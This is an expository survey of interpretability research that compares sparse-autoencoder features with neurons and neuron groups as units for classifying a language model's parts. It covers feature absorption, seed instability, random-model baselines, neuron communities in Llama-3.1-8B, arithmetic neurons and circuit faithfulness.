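Alphabet neurons in GPT-2 and the dense alphabet features have similar names but do different things. The neurons respond to the first letter of the current token, while the features affect the first letter of the next token.

The overlap is some evidence that these functions belong to the model rather than the method, since an SAE can learn directions unrelated to single neurons. But the two classifications aren't independent. The researchers looked for nullspace features because they already knew about entropy neurons, and we can't tell from such a search how many functions the neuron families left out.

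### Evidence that learned features are easier to describe

Features were rated much higher than neurons in early work by Bricken and colleagues, but one person did the rating, and only for one small model. Paulo and colleagues made the comparison in larger models with automated scoring. The language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each unit from 40 passages that activated it. In a test called detection, a model used the description to decide which new passages activated the unit. In another, called fuzzing, the passages had certain tokens highlighted, and the model judged whether the highlighting was correct. Half of the passages activated the unit, so guessing scores about 0.5.

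| Units described | Median fuzzing score | Median detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 features | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |

Paulo and colleagues counted a neuron as active on a token only when it was among the 32 most active there, which made neuron activations sparser and raised the neurons' scores.

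The passages came equally from each tenth of each unit's activation range, so the results show that features are easier to describe across their whole range. Like the earlier ratings, these results don't weight activations by their effect on the model. The lack of weighting probably favours features, because an SAE's training objective pushes weak activations to zero and leaves fewer of them to explain.

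The largest experiment with human judges used image classifiers. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues recruited 481 people for *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024) and tested 80 neurons from each of two networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that didn't, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine. They were right 76.2 percent of the time for ResNet50's neurons and 85.1 percent for its dictionary elements. For VGG16, the figures were 77.1 and 81.5 percent.

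Participants who guess are right half the time, which makes the differences look smaller than they are. If participants recognise the pattern in a share $p$ of trials and guess in the rest, their accuracy is $p+(1-p)/2$. For ResNet50, $p$ is then about 52 percent for neurons and 70 percent for dictionary elements.

These results come from a control that Colin and colleagues added after their first experiment. If one set of images shows monkeys and the other shows vehicles, participants can succeed without noticing what the unit responds to. The researchers therefore matched what the two sets showed as closely as they could, and the advantage of the dictionary elements in ResNet50 grew from about 5 points to 9. They acknowledge that the control worked only partly.

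The experiment's design limits what we can conclude from it about SAEs. Colin and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation, an older method that approximates the activations as sums of non-negative parts. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most, learned ten dictionary elements from the layer's activations on those images, and tested the element that was most often the strongest. A neuron that responds clearly to several things would do worse in this comparison, because the dictionary element could respond to just one of them. Splitting the neuron into modes might produce a similar gain without a dictionary. By a gradient-based estimate, the dictionary elements mattered at least as much as the neurons to the networks' decisions.

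### Larger dictionaries and absorbed features

A model has a fixed number of neurons, but a dictionary of learned features can be any size, and changing its size can change which features it contains as well as how detailed they are. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could have six features, one for each colour or shape, and would use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger one could have nine, one for each combination, and would need only one.

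The L1 penalty favours the larger dictionary's combined features. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions, each present at strength 1. Two separate features have activations that add up to 2, while a combined feature pointing halfway between them needs an activation of only $\sqrt{2}\approx1.41$ to produce the same reconstruction. Half of the features in the small dictionary are colours, but the large one has no colour features, although the network and its activations are the same.

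Leask and colleagues moved features between dictionaries of different sizes learned from a real model. Some features from the larger dictionary improved the smaller one's reconstructions, so the smaller one had missed something. For example, a dictionary of 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", and nothing in the dictionary of 768 resembled it. Other features made the reconstructions worse until they replaced similar existing features. Both kinds appeared at each of the four doublings from 768 to 12,288 features. Leask and colleagues found no sign that one size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and advise choosing the size to suit the task.

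This answer is reasonable for finding a particular concept. Testing whether a model represents individual chemical elements requires a larger dictionary than testing whether it represents chemistry. The answer is less satisfying for classifying the model's parts, because a claim like "a tenth of the features detect tokens" is true only of a dictionary of a certain size.

The same pressure towards fewer active features can make a feature's label wrong. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied features for the first letter of a word. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, one feature seemed to mean "starts with S". It fired on most words that begin with S but not on "short", where a feature specific to that word fired instead.

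Chanin and colleagues compared both features with a linear classifier trained to detect an initial S. The "short" feature's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the classifier's direction as the main feature's was. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. Ablating it made the model worse at naming the first letter, but had little effect if the researchers first removed the part of the feature that lay along the classifier's direction. For that one word, the "short" feature had absorbed the main feature's role of representing the initial S.

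Absorption can occur even in simple data. Chanin and colleagues built artificial data from four perpendicular features and trained an SAE with four features on it. When the true features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. The researchers then made one feature occur only when a more common one was also present, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S". When both were present, the SAE stopped using the common feature and added its direction to the rarer one. The reconstruction was still perfect, with one feature active instead of two.

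They found absorption in every SAE they tested on language models, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAEs trained on less data often had less absorption than those trained on more.

A class can therefore have exceptions that its name doesn't suggest. A monitor built on a "deception" feature might miss some kinds of deception because narrower features had absorbed them. The "short" feature also belongs to two classes, since it detects a word and supplies a letter. Neuron labels have exceptions too, but the dictionary's training objective creates some of the exceptions in feature labels, even if the model represents the broad concept consistently.

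Chanin and colleagues don't regard ordinary splitting as a problem in itself. Separate features for capital and lower-case L are easy to recognise and may be more useful than one feature for both. They also suggest that absorption could help researchers recover hierarchies, because the encoder of an absorbing feature detects only the narrow concept while its decoder writes the broad one as well.

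### Features that change with the random seed

If a dictionary reveals the model's own units, training it again on the same model should give the same features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this with pairs of SAEs trained on the same data in the same order, differing only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose matched the features of the two SAEs to maximize total similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both methods gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

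Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same model shared 42 percent of their 32,768 features in Pythia-160M and 30 percent of their 131,000 features in Llama 3 8B. The shared fraction was smaller for larger dictionaries. Even when they trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35 percent of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others.

Some of the features that failed to recur were meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.87. Its assigned partner in the other SAE fired on fragments inside longer words, often in other languages. Someone classifying the first SAE's features could have reported a group of legal-citation features that someone classifying the second SAE's features would not have found.

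Neurons don't vary in this way. Everyone who downloads a model gets the same neurons with the same weights, so a claim about a particular neuron is easy to check. The low share of universal neurons comes from training the model again, which is a much harder test. A fixed list of neurons is convenient, but that doesn't make them the right units, since a list of every tenth word in a book would be reproducible too.

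Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in the other SAEs. About 52 percent of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent. Agreement was higher than in the earlier study partly because the dictionaries were smaller and only the decoder directions had to match.

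The stable features also mattered more to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features fire less often, and this still did much less damage than removing the stable ones. So two dictionaries can differ in many features and still share most of what matters for the model's predictions. Researchers could restrict a classification to the stable features, which is similar to studying only universal neurons but keeps far more of the units.

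Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that some features may be unstable because several of them share a small subspace, though they don't claim this explains every unstable feature. If twenty features all lie in one plane, many different sets of directions in that plane can reconstruct the activations about equally well, and which set the SAE learns depends on the random seed. In an artificial version of this situation, features outside the plane reappeared almost every time, and those inside it only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable features spanned nearly the same subspace from run to run. For these features, the subspace may be a better unit to classify than any direction within it.

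Instability also affects some classes more than others. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11 percent of those of stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4 percent of the descriptions of unstable features and 32 percent of those of stable ones. Counts of features that detect word fragments are therefore likely to be less reliable than counts of features that detect phrases.

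Training on more data makes SAE features more stable, but some instability remains. Ghosh and colleagues compared an SAE trained on 500 million tokens with SAEs trained on fewer. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 2 percent of features closely matched those of the fully trained version after 5 million tokens, and 29 percent did after 50 million. Reconstruction came close to the full version's quality much sooner, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the features would recur. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data eventually converge, provided that there is only one best set of features and that training finds it. If features share a plane, there may be more than one best set. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues still found about 8 percent of features unstable after 10 billion tokens.

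The choice of SAE matters more. With the L1 penalty, only 0.3 percent of GPT-2 features were unstable, but the SAE explained 83 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 89 percent for TopK at a similar sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues produced a more stable dictionary with nearly the same accuracy by pooling features from many runs, keeping the ones that recurred most, and briefly training a new SAE that started from them. Their method requires training many SAEs to get one.

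### Features from untrained models

A classification of a model's parts should describe something the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual scores can show whether it does. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of them with random weights. A language model then described 100 features from each SAE and took the fuzzing test.

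In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding with new noise every time it occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance. The test can therefore detect meaningless features, but features from a random network still pass it.

In a random network with fixed embeddings, the word "weather" still enters as the same vector every time, and later layers carry some trace of it. An SAE can learn a feature for "weather" from that trace, and the description "fires on the word weather" will be accurate. (Paulo and colleagues reported scores near chance for a random baseline, but their baseline used an untrained SAE.) A large class of token detectors in a dictionary is therefore weak evidence about what the model learned, even if every description in the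 class is correct.

Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random models when they measured how many different tokens activated each SAE feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as abstract features should, whereas features in random models responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. The gap in description scores between trained and random models was also larger for the smallest models. Heap and colleagues don't conclude that SAEs fail on trained models.

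Recurrence across seeds also distinguishes the two cases. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with different seeds on a random copy of GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, although many features still had high-scoring descriptions.

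## The case for small groups of neurons as the unit

The features that a sparse autoencoder learns depend partly on its size and random seed. Researchers can instead identify a function spread over many neurons by finding which of the model's own neurons act together. The parts to classify would then be small groups of neurons that recur across many texts.

Researchers usually look for such groups by choosing a task, such as naming state capitals, and tracing the neurons it depends on. This finds groups only for tasks that somebody thought to test. Shilov, Fel and colleagues instead started from ten million varied prompts and looked for neurons that repeatedly mattered together (*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, 2026). The study comes from Goodfire, as do the main arguments for single neurons.

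### Finding groups without choosing a task

Shilov and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B, which has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers. For every prompt, they looked only at the last token and took the next token that the model considered most likely, $\hat{y}$. They scored each neuron with the simplest form of attribution, its activation $h$ times the gradient of that token's log probability:

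$$a=\left|\,h\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y}\mid x)}{\partial h}\right|$$

The researchers kept the top five neurons in each of the first 30 layers, which makes 150 per prompt.

They then built a graph that links two neurons if they appear in these lists for the same prompts unusually often. Raw counts would be misleading because two unrelated neurons that each appear on a tenth of the ten million prompts will coincide on about 100,000 of them by chance. But two neurons that each appear on only 1,000 prompts should almost never coincide, so if they do 50 times, they are probably connected. They therefore weighted each link by a z-score, which measures how far the count exceeds the number expected by chance.

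Shilov and colleagues divided this graph into groups with the Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding clusters in networks. Roughly, the algorithm keeps neurons together if the average link between them is heavier than a resolution setting, $\gamma$, so a higher $\gamma$ gives smaller groups. They ran it at six values of $\gamma$ and pooled the results, keeping groups of up to 128 neurons. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which were among the most important for more than a fifth of all prompts.

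Neurons that matter on the same prompts don't necessarily do anything together, so the researchers tested each group causally on another ten million prompts. They measured changes in the model's prediction by the KL divergence between the original distribution over next tokens, $p$, and the altered one, $q$:

$$D(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_t p(t)\,\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

It is zero if the two are identical. If the model was originally certain of a token, a divergence of 0.2 means that the token's probability has fallen to about 82 percent, and 0.7 means that it has fallen to about 50 percent. A group explains a set of layers on a given prompt if it passes three tests:

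- **Necessity:** zeroing the group's neurons in those layers gives a divergence of at least 0.7.
- **Sufficiency:** zeroing all the other MLP neurons in those layers, except the always-on ones, gives a divergence of at most 0.2.
- **Layer necessity:** zeroing the group and the others together, again except the always-on ones, gives a divergence of at least 0.7.

Without the last test, a group could pass just by cancelling out other neurons in the same layers. Removing such a group would do damage even if removing the layers' whole MLP output would not. "Sufficient" also has a narrow meaning here, because the attention heads and the MLPs in all the other layers keep working.

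### The words that follow "an"

One of the groups makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Its six neurons are each in a different layer, between layers 2 and 14. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model normally predicts "essential" with 75 percent probability. With the six neurons removed, its top prediction is "crucial", which would fit after "a".

Shilov and colleagues tested the group on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", sampled without checking whether the group had passed its tests on them. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. They then kept the six neurons and four always-on ones, and zeroed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers. The median divergence was 0.053. Keeping only the always-on neurons gave 3.15, so they can't explain this result. Removing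 just the six gave a higher divergence than removing them along with all the others except the always-on neurons, so the other neurons in these layers may push the prediction further off when the six are missing.

The group is also specific to prompts ending in "an", which made up 99.7 percent of the 20,339 held-out prompts on which it passed all three tests. The group matters little for some prompts with this ending, particularly common expressions such as "to give you an", which the model completes with "example" even without the group.

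Choosing "an" in the first place is a different task, and *We found an neuron in GPT-2* describes a single neuron in another model, GPT-2 Large, that promotes "an". The researchers gave the model a sentence about picking fruit from an apple tree, then changed "apple" to "lemon", so that the model predicted "a". Restoring this one neuron's original activation recovered 50 percent of the lost difference between the scores of "an" and "a", while restoring the whole layer recovered 49 percent. This test used only one sentence, but the neuron's activation also tracked predictions of "an" across about 10 million tokens of text.

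### Redundant neurons and critical ones

Shilov and colleagues tested how the six neurons in the Llama group work together by trying all 64 combinations of kept and removed neurons on 100 prompts where the group had passed its tests. They kept the other neurons in the six layers off throughout, except for the always-on ones.

| Neurons kept from the group | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
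| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

When the neuron in layer 14 is the only one left in the group, it performs most of the group's function, and removing it raises the divergence by 3.88. Removing it from the full group raises the divergence by at most 0.01. Ablating these neurons one at a time would therefore make them all seem unimportant. Because the effect of ablating a neuron depends on which others are present, a single ablation can't justify a label such as "has no effect on grammar". Shilov and colleagues call this arrangement redundant voting.

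Redundancy can also arise because other components take over after an ablation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites the Hydra effect, in which backup attention heads contribute more once researchers remove the important ones. The other five neurons can't respond this way to the loss of the layer 14 neuron, because they are all in earlier layers. Either their output is enough without it, or later layers compensate.

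Individual neurons can still be interpretable despite this redundancy. If all six push towards words that start with a vowel, each can have that label, even though the model can do without any one of them. Shone and Dunlap found something similar for facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, yet those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Redundancy is a bigger problem for classifications that define a neuron's role by what goes wrong without it.

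*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) studied a model whose MLP layers contain explicit logical operations. Ablating a readable unit in this model changed its predictions by less than 0.001 nats of KL divergence. Removing the direction that separates function words from content words in the first layer's output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of the same size. The paper concludes that researchers should instead ablate directions in redundant networks, because this removes a feature at once from all the units that carry it. Ablating a group of neurons can do the same if the group includes every neuron that carries the feature.

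Other groups in Llama have much less redundancy. One group of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text. In a passage about malware disguised as "Delta.exe", removing the group changes the next word from "Delta" to "location". Removing a single neuron in layer 23 raises the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so ablating neurons one at a time would have found an important part in this case. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports the opposite pattern for sets of four neurons in two smaller Llama models. Masking fewer than four does only mild damage, but masking all four raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by up to five or six orders of magnitude.

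But a large effect doesn't show what a group of neurons represents. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that answered questions about capital cities. Zeroing them cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect. The neurons were producing a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and they showed no sign of carrying information about any particular city.

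Shilov and colleagues also used zeroing, so some of their groups could have this problem. Setting aside the always-on neurons should remove the most obvious cases. The "an" group seems unaffected because it passes its tests almost only after "an", but replacing its activations with those from prompts ending in "a" would check this more directly.

### Twenty-eight neurons that add

The best-understood group performs addition, and its neurons differ from one another systematically. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month is six months after August. They found that the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 into February. They then took the part of the model's internal state that carries the answer in a question about months and copied it into an ordinary addition problem. The model gave the expected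 sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60 percent of the time, and it never answered with a month.

To find the neurons responsible, Feucht and colleagues located a subspace of the residual stream that carries the answer just after layer 18. They then measured how much of each layer-18 neuron's output vector lies in that subspace. They chose a cutoff by eye, and 28 neurons passed it. Zeroing these neurons cut accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent, while zeroing all the other neurons in the layer, more than 14,000, cut it only to 86 percent. The neurons that passed the same cutoff for months and weekdays were all among the 28, so the model reuses neurons across tasks.

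Each neuron's activation rises and falls at regular intervals as the sum increases. The intervals, or periods, are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and they divide the neurons into six clusters. For a sum $n$, the neurons of period $T$ together write a vector that points at an angle of

$$\theta_T=\frac{360^\circ\times n}{T}$$

in a plane reserved for that period. For 18 + 4 = 22, the angles are 0° for period 2, 144° for period 5, 72° for period 10 and 36° for period 20, after subtracting full turns. Period 10 gives the last digit, and the longer periods show roughly how large the number is.

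The short periods are useful because the long ones can barely distinguish neighbouring numbers. Suppose later layers score each candidate answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and the angle written in the plane. The correct answer, 22, scores 1 with either period 100 or period 2, while its neighbour 23 scores 0.998 with period 100 and −1 with period 2. The model has two neurons of period 2, and zeroing them shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours, as this account predicts.

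Grouping these neurons by period gives a better classification than most neuron families do, because a neuron's period predicts both which sums activate it and which plane it writes to. Grouping them by the similarity of their output vectors produces the same clusters without using their activations. The neurons in a cluster also combine differently from those in the "an" group. For example, the six neurons with period 5 write in several directions within their plane, and only their sum points at the answer, so a label for any one of them is incomplete if it leaves out the other five.

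Feucht and colleagues probably missed some neurons with long periods, since most of the new errors when only the 28 neurons were kept involved large numbers. They studied one model and didn't test subtraction. The larger search by Shilov and colleagues offers some support, because it also found an addition group, with eight neurons in layers 18 and 19. Their attribution score ranked 17 of the 28 neurons among the top 40 in layer 18 for addition, and 14 of the 15 weekday neurons among the top 40 for weekdays. The two studies share three authors, but Arora and colleagues also found neurons that track the ones and tens digits of a sum in the instruction-tuned version of the model.

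### Classes of groups compared with families of neurons

A group of this kind differs from a neuron family because its members act together and may do different jobs. A neuron that suppresses years and one that suppresses opening brackets belong to the same family, but they may never act on the same prediction. The counterpart of a neuron family is therefore a class of groups with similar functions.

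Shilov and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sort 5,281 groups into eight such classes. These were the groups found at one resolution setting that had passed the tests on at least ten prompts. The last column gives each class's share of the prompts that these groups explain.

| Class | Example of what a group does | Share of groups | Share of explained prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | Completes "take into account" | 42.3% | 31.3% |
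| Token suppression | Holds down "salt" where the model would overuse it | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | Closes a bracket | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Topic | Promotes football vocabulary | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Sub-word completion | Finishes a word that the tokeniser has split | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | Adds two numbers | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Grammar | Promotes a vowel-initial word after "an" | 2.9% | 15.3% |
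| Other | Has varied effects with no clear pattern | 5.3% | 2.5% |

The two shares differ most for grammar, where about 150 groups account for nearly a sixth of the explained prompts. There are three times as many topic groups, but they explain far fewer prompts. A count of units can therefore be a poor guide to what a model does most often, and the same is presumably true of counts of neurons.

Several classes resemble families that researchers had already found. Token suppression groups, like suppression neurons, are mostly in the last layers. One consists of two neurons in layer 29 that suppress "fraction" and related words. Topic groups resemble the context neurons that Gurnee and colleagues described. Sub-word completion is most common in the first layer, where many token detectors also are, but it has a second peak around layers 15 to 17. Unlike most prediction neurons, common-phrase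 groups can depend on the intended expression. For example, one promotes "each" only when "other" is about to follow.

The classes for copying, arithmetic and closing brackets have no counterpart among the standard families, perhaps because these tasks take several neurons. No class resembles position neurons, attention-deactivation neurons or entropy neurons. The method would tend to miss some of these because it excludes neurons that matter on a large share of prompts, as well as the last two layers, where attribution was less concentrated on a few neurons and where entropy neurons are likely to be.

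The labels are less certain than the causal tests. The labelling model saw up to 100 prompts per group, and only prompts the group had passed, so it had little evidence of where a label failed. Its instructions also gave expected frequencies for two of the vaguer labels, based on a manual review of 1,378 groups, which may have made it use those labels less. The name "token suppression" is imprecise, since the class includes groups that promote a token regardless of context. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that labels may be wrong or too broad and present the classes only as an illustration.

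### How many predictions the groups explain

On 10.3 percent of held-out prompts, at least one group passed all three tests in at least one layer. The share was 8.7 percent when a single group had to explain at least four layers together and 3.3 percent when it had to explain at least twelve. Groups of 16 neurons or fewer explained at least one layer on 6.7 percent of prompts.

Some of this coverage would arise by chance, because the method tries thousands of groups and many combinations of layers. Shilov and colleagues measured how much in a separate run with one million prompts. They swapped neurons between groups within each layer, which preserved the size of each group, its layers and how often each neuron appeared. The shuffled groups explained 2.9 percent of prompts and the real ones 9.9 percent, so which neurons are grouped together accounts for about 7 percentage points of the coverage.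 The twelve-layer figure has no such baseline, so it isn't clear how much of the 3.3 percent is due to chance.

Groups built from the strongest activations, without gradients, explained only 2.7 percent, slightly less than the shuffled groups. Neurons that are strongly active on the same texts don't necessarily work together, so any method that sorts neurons only by what activates them may group ones that don't.

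Even 10 percent is a modest result for a theory of the model's parts, especially since a prompt counts if it qualifies in just one of 32 layers. Shilov and colleagues don't treat it as an upper limit. The search may have missed groups because the prompts contained too few examples, attribution failed, or the algorithm divided the graph badly. It also covered only the last token of each prompt. In "2+5=", some neurons might process the 2 and the 5 where they occur, and the method can't connect these with the neurons that add them at the end.

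*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) suggests that many important neurons don't fit easily into groups. Its automatic pipeline grouped units by concept on 100 questions about state capitals, and placed 21.6 percent of the important neurons in a group, compared with 60.2 percent of transcoder features. The paper takes this as a sign that many neurons have no clean concept, but a pipeline that groups by concept might also miss neurons that work together for another reason.

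### Where one group ends and another begins

Unlike neurons, groups depend on how researchers define them. The best single resolution setting explained 5.7 percent of prompts and all six settings together explained 10.3 percent, so no one setting finds most of the groups. Leask and colleagues found a similar problem with dictionaries, since no single size gave a complete list of features.

At each setting, the algorithm also assigns every neuron to exactly one group, which is awkward if neurons have several functions. The Colorado neuron that Tigges and colleagues describe also has a mode for tornadoes, so the algorithm would have to group it with either its Colorado partners or its tornado partners. Pooling the groups from several settings allows some overlap, but only between groups of different resolutions.

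More than one set of neurons may be enough to change even a single prediction. Cammarata's essay describes 18 neurons in Qwen3-32B whose removal changes the answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz produced the same kind of change in three smaller models by giving 12 neurons in each the activations they had on a simpler question whose answer was Simba. Tests of all 4,096 subsets of the 12 showed that four neurons were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. Across all the questions where the 12 neurons changed the answer, two non-overlapping subsets could each change it in 3 of 10 cases for the smaller Qwen model, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma. This was more common when the model's original answer had been uncertain, though Yavuz noticed the pattern only after looking at the data.

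Much larger groups can also be meaningful. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) identified the most important 0.1 percent of neurons for each of 46 tasks in six models. Pairs of tasks from the same domain, such as language or social reasoning, shared 12.9 percent of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0 percent for pairs from different domains. Disabling the neurons for one task lowered accuracy by 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in its domain and by 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. So a neuron could belong both to a small group for one grammatical rule and to a large group for language in general.

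Some functions may not correspond to any set of neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained small recurrent networks on 11 tasks and tried to disable one task without harming another. In networks that use the tanh nonlinearity, none of the ways they tried to divide the neurons separated the two tasks well, but removing certain subspaces did. In networks that use softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, sets of neurons were enough. The MLPs in language models use nonlinearities closer to softplus than to tanh, which slightly favors groups of neurons as the unit. Saha and colleagues also separated grammar from meaning in language models, but they used a layer's overall representation, averaged over all tokens, so this result provides little evidence about MLP neurons.

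## How many neurons a prediction depends on

If a model spread each step of its computation thinly across its neurons, no small set could carry out a step by itself, and keeping 200 neurons out of hundreds of thousands would preserve almost nothing. Shilov and colleagues searched without choosing tasks in advance and found small sets of neurons that were enough for a minority of predictions. In the more common test, researchers choose a behaviour, rank the neurons by attribution, and find how few can sustain it. Arora and colleagues did this for Llama 3.1 8B and found that neurons did about as well as learned features.

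### Faithfulness and completeness

To test a circuit, Arora and colleagues hold every unit outside it at its average activation over a dataset. They then measure how strongly the model still prefers the right answer to a wrong one. Write $m(C)$ for this preference when only the units in circuit $C$ respond to the input, $m(\bar{C})$ when only the units outside it do, $m(M)$ for the intact model, and $m(\varnothing)$ when no unit does. Averaged over the test examples, the two scores are

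$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},\qquad \text{completeness}=\frac{m(\bar{C})-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose the intact model scores "are" 5 points above "is", and this lead falls to 1 point when every unit is held at its average. If the lead is 4.6 with only the circuit working, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9. If the lead is 1.4 with everything except the circuit working, completeness is (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.1.

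A circuit needs both a faithfulness score and a completeness score because neurons can be redundant. Six neurons make Llama follow "an" with a vowel. The two in layers 5 and 14 do nearly as well as all six, so they would make a faithful circuit. But the other four can produce most of the effect without them, so that circuit would be far from complete.

### Singular and plural verbs

Arora and colleagues used a standard benchmark in which the model chooses between the singular and plural forms of a verb. The easiest of its four tasks uses prompts like "The parents", which should continue with "are", not "is". The others add a second noun that could mislead the model, as in "The secretaries near the cars" or "The athlete that the managers like". For each task, they ranked units by their attribution on 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural. They then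 tested the top-ranked units on 40 other pairs.

Earlier studies of circuits often made neurons look worse than they are because they used the coordinates of the MLP's output instead of the activations inside the MLP. The output is a vector in the residual stream, where the axes have no special status. Arora and colleagues used the activations and got circuits about 100 times smaller. A neuron's output vector generally has an entry in every one of Llama's 4,096 residual-stream coordinates, so preserving a single neuron's contribution can take thousands of output coordinates. The attribution scores were also more spread out for activations than for outputs, with more outliers, which helps a method that picks the highest scores first.

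The factor of 100 is good evidence that neurons are better units than residual-stream coordinates, but weaker evidence that they are better than other directions in the MLP's hidden layer. Testing the second claim would require comparing neurons with random mixtures of their activations, like those Gurnee and colleagues used as a control for universal neurons.

With integrated gradients as the attribution method, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features did. The gap closed when Arora and colleagues switched to RelP (relevance patching), which they and another group developed at about the same time. RelP scores a neuron $v$ by

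$$a(v)=\bigl(v(x)-v(x')\bigr)\,\frac{\partial \tilde{m}(x)}{\partial v}$$

where $x$ is the original sentence, $x'$ is its partner with the other grammatical number, and $\tilde{m}$ is the preference for the right verb as computed by a simplified copy of the model. The copy gives exactly the same output on $x$, but it treats three quantities as constants when computing gradients: the attention weights, the denominator of each normalisation, and the factor $1/(1+e^{-z})$ in SiLU.

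A single neuron's gate shows why RelP helps. SiLU reaches its lowest value, about −0.28, at an input of about −1.28, where its slope is zero. Multiplying the input by the slope therefore gives an attribution of zero, even though setting the input to zero would change the output by 0.28. RelP holds SiLU's sigmoid factor constant at 0.218, and $-1.28\times0.218$ gives the correct −0.28. Integrated gradients also address this problem, but they used ten backward passes through the model here, while RelP needs one.

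Gated neurons require another correction because they multiply two numbers that both depend on the input. If the numbers are 3 and 4, the product is 12, but multiplying each number by its gradient gives 12 twice, for a total of 24. RelP halves the gradients, so the attributions add up to 12. Without the halving, a path's attribution would double every time the path passed through an MLP.

With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons had near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token, so a five-word prompt has more than two million candidates. The circuits were about as small as those made from SAE features. Results were similar in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, where wider SAEs didn't produce noticeably smaller circuits. Neurons also stayed competitive when the attribution method was given only the original sentences, without the sentences paired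 with them, which matters for behaviours that nobody knows how to turn into such pairs.

The 200 neurons perform only part of the computation that predicts the next word. All the sentences in a task follow one template, so the average activations of the other neurons probably still indicate that a verb comes next, and the circuit only has to determine whether it is singular or plural. The attention heads, which aren't part of these circuits, also still operate. Setting the other neurons to zero removes the information in their averages, and Arora and colleagues report that neurons were still the sparsest units under that test.

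A small set of neurons can also have many connections. To find out which connections mattered, Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 neurons with the highest attribution and removed the weakest connections between them. They still had to keep about 100,000 to reach a faithfulness of 80 percent.

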